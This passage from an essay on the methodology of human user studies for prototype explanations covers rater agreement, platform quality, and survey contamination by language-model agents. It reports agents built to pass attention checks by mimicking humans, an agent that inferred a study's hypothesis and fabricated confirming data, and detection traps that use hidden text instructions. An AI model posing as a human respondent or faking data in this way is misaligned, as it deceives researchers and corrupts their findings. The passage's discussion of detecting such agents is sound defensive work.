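Ratings need the same correction. Adamczyk and colleagues showed 26 people six examples per question and apparently pooled the resulting 156 ratings. If ρ between one person's ratings is 0.2, the design effect is 2 and the 156 ratings count as 78 independent ratings. The average similarity rating of 3.15 is then only 1.2 standard errors above the midpoint and no longer significant, while the higher ratings for visibility and coherence are still clearly above it. They also found that ratings differed significantly between images, so with only six images the averages depend on which ones the researchers chose.

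### When raters disagree

Krippendorff's alpha measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is what would result from randomly reassigning all the answers. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two people judge whether each of ten prototypes matches its region. Both answer "alike" for five pairs and "not alike" for three, and they disagree on two, so the observed disagreement is 0.2. Of their 20 answers, 12 are "alike" and 8 are "not alike". The probability that two answers drawn at random differ is 2 × 12 × 8 / (20 × 19) = 0.505, so Krippendorff's α is 1 − 0.2 / 0.505, or 0.60.

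Now suppose both answer "alike" for eight pairs and disagree on the other two. They still agree on 80% of the pairs, but 18 of the 20 answers are "alike", so the expected disagreement is only 0.19 and α is −0.06. Alpha can therefore be low simply because nearly every item is good. This could easily happen with a method such as TesNet, because workers in the pairwise study accepted its prototypes 95% of the time. Researchers should report the raw agreement and the share of each answer alongside α.

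For ratings on a scale, α usually uses the squared distance between two answers, so a disagreement between 1 and 4 counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2. Even trained raters may not agree closely on such scales. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) had two researchers rate survey answers on three five-point scales. The α was 0.72 for how likely a language model was to have written the answer, 0.63 for how polished it was and 0.47 for how detailed it was. Xu and Malkin had considered the last two scales more objective than the first.

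Low agreement can mean that raters were careless or that they judged different properties. If half of the raters compare colours and the other half compare shapes, α may be close to zero even though everyone answered carefully. Showing some pairs twice would help distinguish these cases, because someone who clicks at random will often contradict their earlier answer, while someone who always judges by shape will mostly repeat it. Screening workers against an answer key, as in the pairwise study, can raise agreement by removing either kind of rater.

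An average can be precise even when individuals disagree. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.2, the averages of two separate groups of 20 raters correlate at about 0.83. But if half of the raters give a match 1 out of 4 and the other half give it 4, no rater's score is close to the average of 2.5, so the spread of the ratings matters as much as the mean.

### Careless workers and different platforms

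Workers who click without looking make the methods seem more alike. If 10% of participants guess, a 10-point difference shrinks to 9 points, and the required sample size rises from 141 to about 174 per group. If 40% guess, the difference shrinks to 6 points and the required sample size rises to about 390 per group.

A researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* estimates that 5% to 10% of online data are probably junk, depending on the platform, so a figure of 10% is plausible. He also criticises colleagues for drawing conclusions from raw Mechanical Turk data without the basic checks that other platforms build in.

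The largest recent comparison, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Platforms that maintain their own pool of participants delivered better human data on nearly all measures than marketplaces that pass respondents on from other suppliers. This difference was several times larger than the effect of automated respondents or of people using language models. The better platforms cost more per person but less per usable answer.

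Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that Prolific, which runs such a pool, funded the study and employs its lead author. Independent researchers therefore need to confirm a finding that favours Prolific's type of platform.

The participants in HIVE, the pairwise study and the ProtoConcepts study came from Mechanical Turk. The platform closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), so researchers can no longer repeat these studies with the same pool of workers. If a replication on another platform gives a different result, the change of participants could be one reason.

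### Answers from language models

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a language model's answers can enter a dataset: people use a model to help them answer, automated agents complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents maintain an account on a recruitment platform without human involvement. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised the recruitment platform Prolific, but the distinction is useful because each case needs different evidence and countermeasures.

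Xu and Malkin measured the first kind with a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They suspected participants of using a language model if they copied survey text and pasted in other text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using one. They suspected 8% of the 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people.

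Looser signs of LLM use give higher estimates. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. This figure is better read as an upper limit on LLM use, because people also copy text to look up a word or to move their own sentences.

The second kind is technically possible. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that simulates reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. When a survey contains a picture, the agent first has a language model describe it in words, so in a prototype study it might miss the difference between two patches of brown feathers and still pass every attention check.

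To find out how common such agents are, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept five tests that these people rarely failed and that commercial agents often did, then used them on seven platforms. Three of these platforms supplied participants for prototype studies:

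| Source | People | Failed at least one of the five tests | Prototype studies that recruited there |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% | – |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% | splitting prototypes (YoursProtoP), removing planted faults (Proto-RSet) |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% | EPIC, DisParQ |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% | HIVE, pairwise study, ProtoPool, ProtoConcepts |

The failure rates apply to 2026, not to earlier studies. HIVE appeared before ChatGPT, so its data may contain careless or scripted answers but not answers from today's chatbots. Chatbot answers may have contaminated some of the data in the more recent Clickworker studies, but the 14.3% failure rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 9% to 22%) and includes people who failed a test for other reasons, such as pasting text.

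*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports much lower figures for agents, 11% to 16% on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% elsewhere. The detected responses looked more like those of older scripted bots than those of language models. Retraction Watch reports that the participants had high approval ratings, which may have kept out some bad accounts, and that the detection tool came from Prolific. The three figures for Mechanical Turk differ so much mainly because one study counted suspected help with writing, another counted failures on any of five tests, and the third counted automated agents.

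Such answers can change a result. Zhang and colleagues asked how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI, and respondents who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, against 1.04 for those who passed. That question was likely to divide these two groups, so ratings of bird patches may shift less. But a model's answers don't necessarily pull a score towards chance, as random clicking does, and a model that compares pictures well could make an explanation seem clearer than it is to people.

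### Which checks still work

Passing an attention check is no longer evidence that a respondent is human, but researchers can still use comprehension checks to catch poor answers. In the drone survey, 67.4% of suspected language-model users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people pasted in their written answers and clicked through the rest of the survey without reading it.

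Zhang and colleagues kept five tests. The most effective one examines typing for signs such as unusually fast or uniform keystrokes. Another asks for something a language model can do and people generally can't. Two use transparent text, which people don't see, to tell an agent to give an unlikely answer. The last is reCAPTCHA, a common bot detector.

Together the tests caught every commercial agent that ran on simple instructions, but only about 67% of the surveys that the agent Atlas completed with a person's help. One expert who knew the tests and could practise on the survey built an agent that they never caught. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants received $1, so for now such an agent would lose money. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests so that nobody can prepare for them.

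Participants in prototype studies mostly click, so the typing test can't be used. Asking them to type what a prototype and its match have in common would make the test usable and also show which property they judged.

Asking respondents whether they used AI helps detect agents that answer truthfully. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin had three commercial agents attempt their survey 270 times. Gemini refused every time. Claude and Perplexity completed 63 surveys and disclosed in 61 of them that a model had supplied the answers. When the researchers asked for answers without AI, Claude refused all 30 attempts and Perplexity completed seven of 30.

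The same request reduced suspected use among people on Prolific from four in 50 to none, but the change was not statistically significant. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk had a worse side effect, since 29.4% of the answers there were irrelevant or as short as "yes".

Odd response times are weak evidence that participants are bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, the researchers now accept that the response-time patterns that had made them suspect bots in their own Prolific data were not enough to establish this. Speed is no better a sign of language-model use, because suspected users in the drone survey took longer than other participants, with a median of about ten minutes against six.

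Researchers can also recruit in two stages, as Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*. A short first study identifies people who give high-quality answers, and researchers then invite only those people to the main study. For prototype studies, the first stage should test attention with questions that have clear answers, because selecting people for their opinions about prototypes would bias the main study.

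### Language models as substitute participants

Some researchers use language models as participants on purpose, because they are cheap and quick. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated a user study of two kinds of explanation, replacing the human participants with seven language models. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but how well they did so varied with the model and with settings such as whether it had access to its earlier answers.

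*ConSim* (2025) tests concept-based explanations by having language models predict a classifier's output. The paper presents this as an approximation that can show which explanations are worth testing with people, not as a replacement for those tests. Both papers used models that are now old, so newer ones may do better or worse.

Models may find it harder to imitate how people judge pictures than how they follow an argument. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) compared models that accept images and video with 673 people who had reported their perceptions of videos. The models often identified what a video showed, but they agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other. Their ratings were too low on average and too close to the middle of the scale. In a prototype study, ratings bunched around the middle would hide differences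 between methods.

None of these three studies tested prototype explanations. DisParQ's part-finding task would be a good place to start, because a model's answers could be compared with the existing human ones. The model would have to match people's overall accuracy of 69%, do poorly on the same prototypes and choose the same wrong regions. Otherwise, a test that used the model could favour an explanation that people can't follow.

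Another risk with images is that a multimodal model's own image network may respond to the same invisible features as the classifier, such as traces of image compression. The model could then rate a match as convincing even though it makes no sense to people.

Running one model many times doesn't produce a large sample. If 100 runs correlate at 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.8 = 80.2, and the runs count as little more than one participant.

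Models are more useful for finding faults in a questionnaire before people see it. Researchers could give a model the species numbers and confidence scores from the pairwise study, but not the pictures. If it predicts nearly every decision, participants could also do so without looking at the pictures.

### Practices that reduce error

Preregistration means publishing the main question, the number of participants, the rules for excluding people and the planned analysis before collecting data. Without it, researchers can try several analyses and report one that gave a significant result, perhaps without noticing. Comparing seven methods in pairs takes 21 tests. If the methods were equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one result with p < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66%. Requiring p < 0.0024 for each test would lower that chance to about 5%.

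Researchers also need to fix their exclusion rules in advance, to show readers that they didn't choose them after seeing whom the rules would remove. In the study of planted faults, the researchers excluded 20 of the 51 people who finished. Reporting the results for all 51 as well would show how much the exclusions affected the findings.

A control group without explanations, which HIVE lacked, should see the same images and predictions as the other groups. Researchers should recruit it from the same platform during the same period, so that differences in recruitment don't look like effects of the explanation.

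Participants shouldn't know which method is the researchers' own. Neutral labels and a random left-right order are enough in most studies, but the display itself can reveal the method, as it did when users compared split prototypes with the originals. Hiding the method matters for automated respondents too, since Westwood found that his agent could infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that confirmed it.

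The researchers who developed a method usually ran the user study that supports it, as with ProtoPool, ProtoConcepts, EPIC and DisParQ. An independent team repeating a study would choose other photographs and retrain the models, so its results would also show how much the original result depended on the particular photographs and trained models. The team should plan for a smaller difference than the published one, because small studies tend to overestimate the differences they detect.

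Others can check a result only if they have the materials. In the dispute over automated survey-takers, Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify the Prolific study's claims because the company has not given outside researchers access to its detection tool. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood withheld the code for his agent. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, published their anonymised data and survey questions.

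The materials for a prototype study should include every screen as participants saw it, with the images, rectangles and instructions. The data should have one row per answer, recording the participant, image, method, response and time taken. Readers could then fit a mixed-effects model and calculate ρ from the answers instead of assuming a value such as 0.2.
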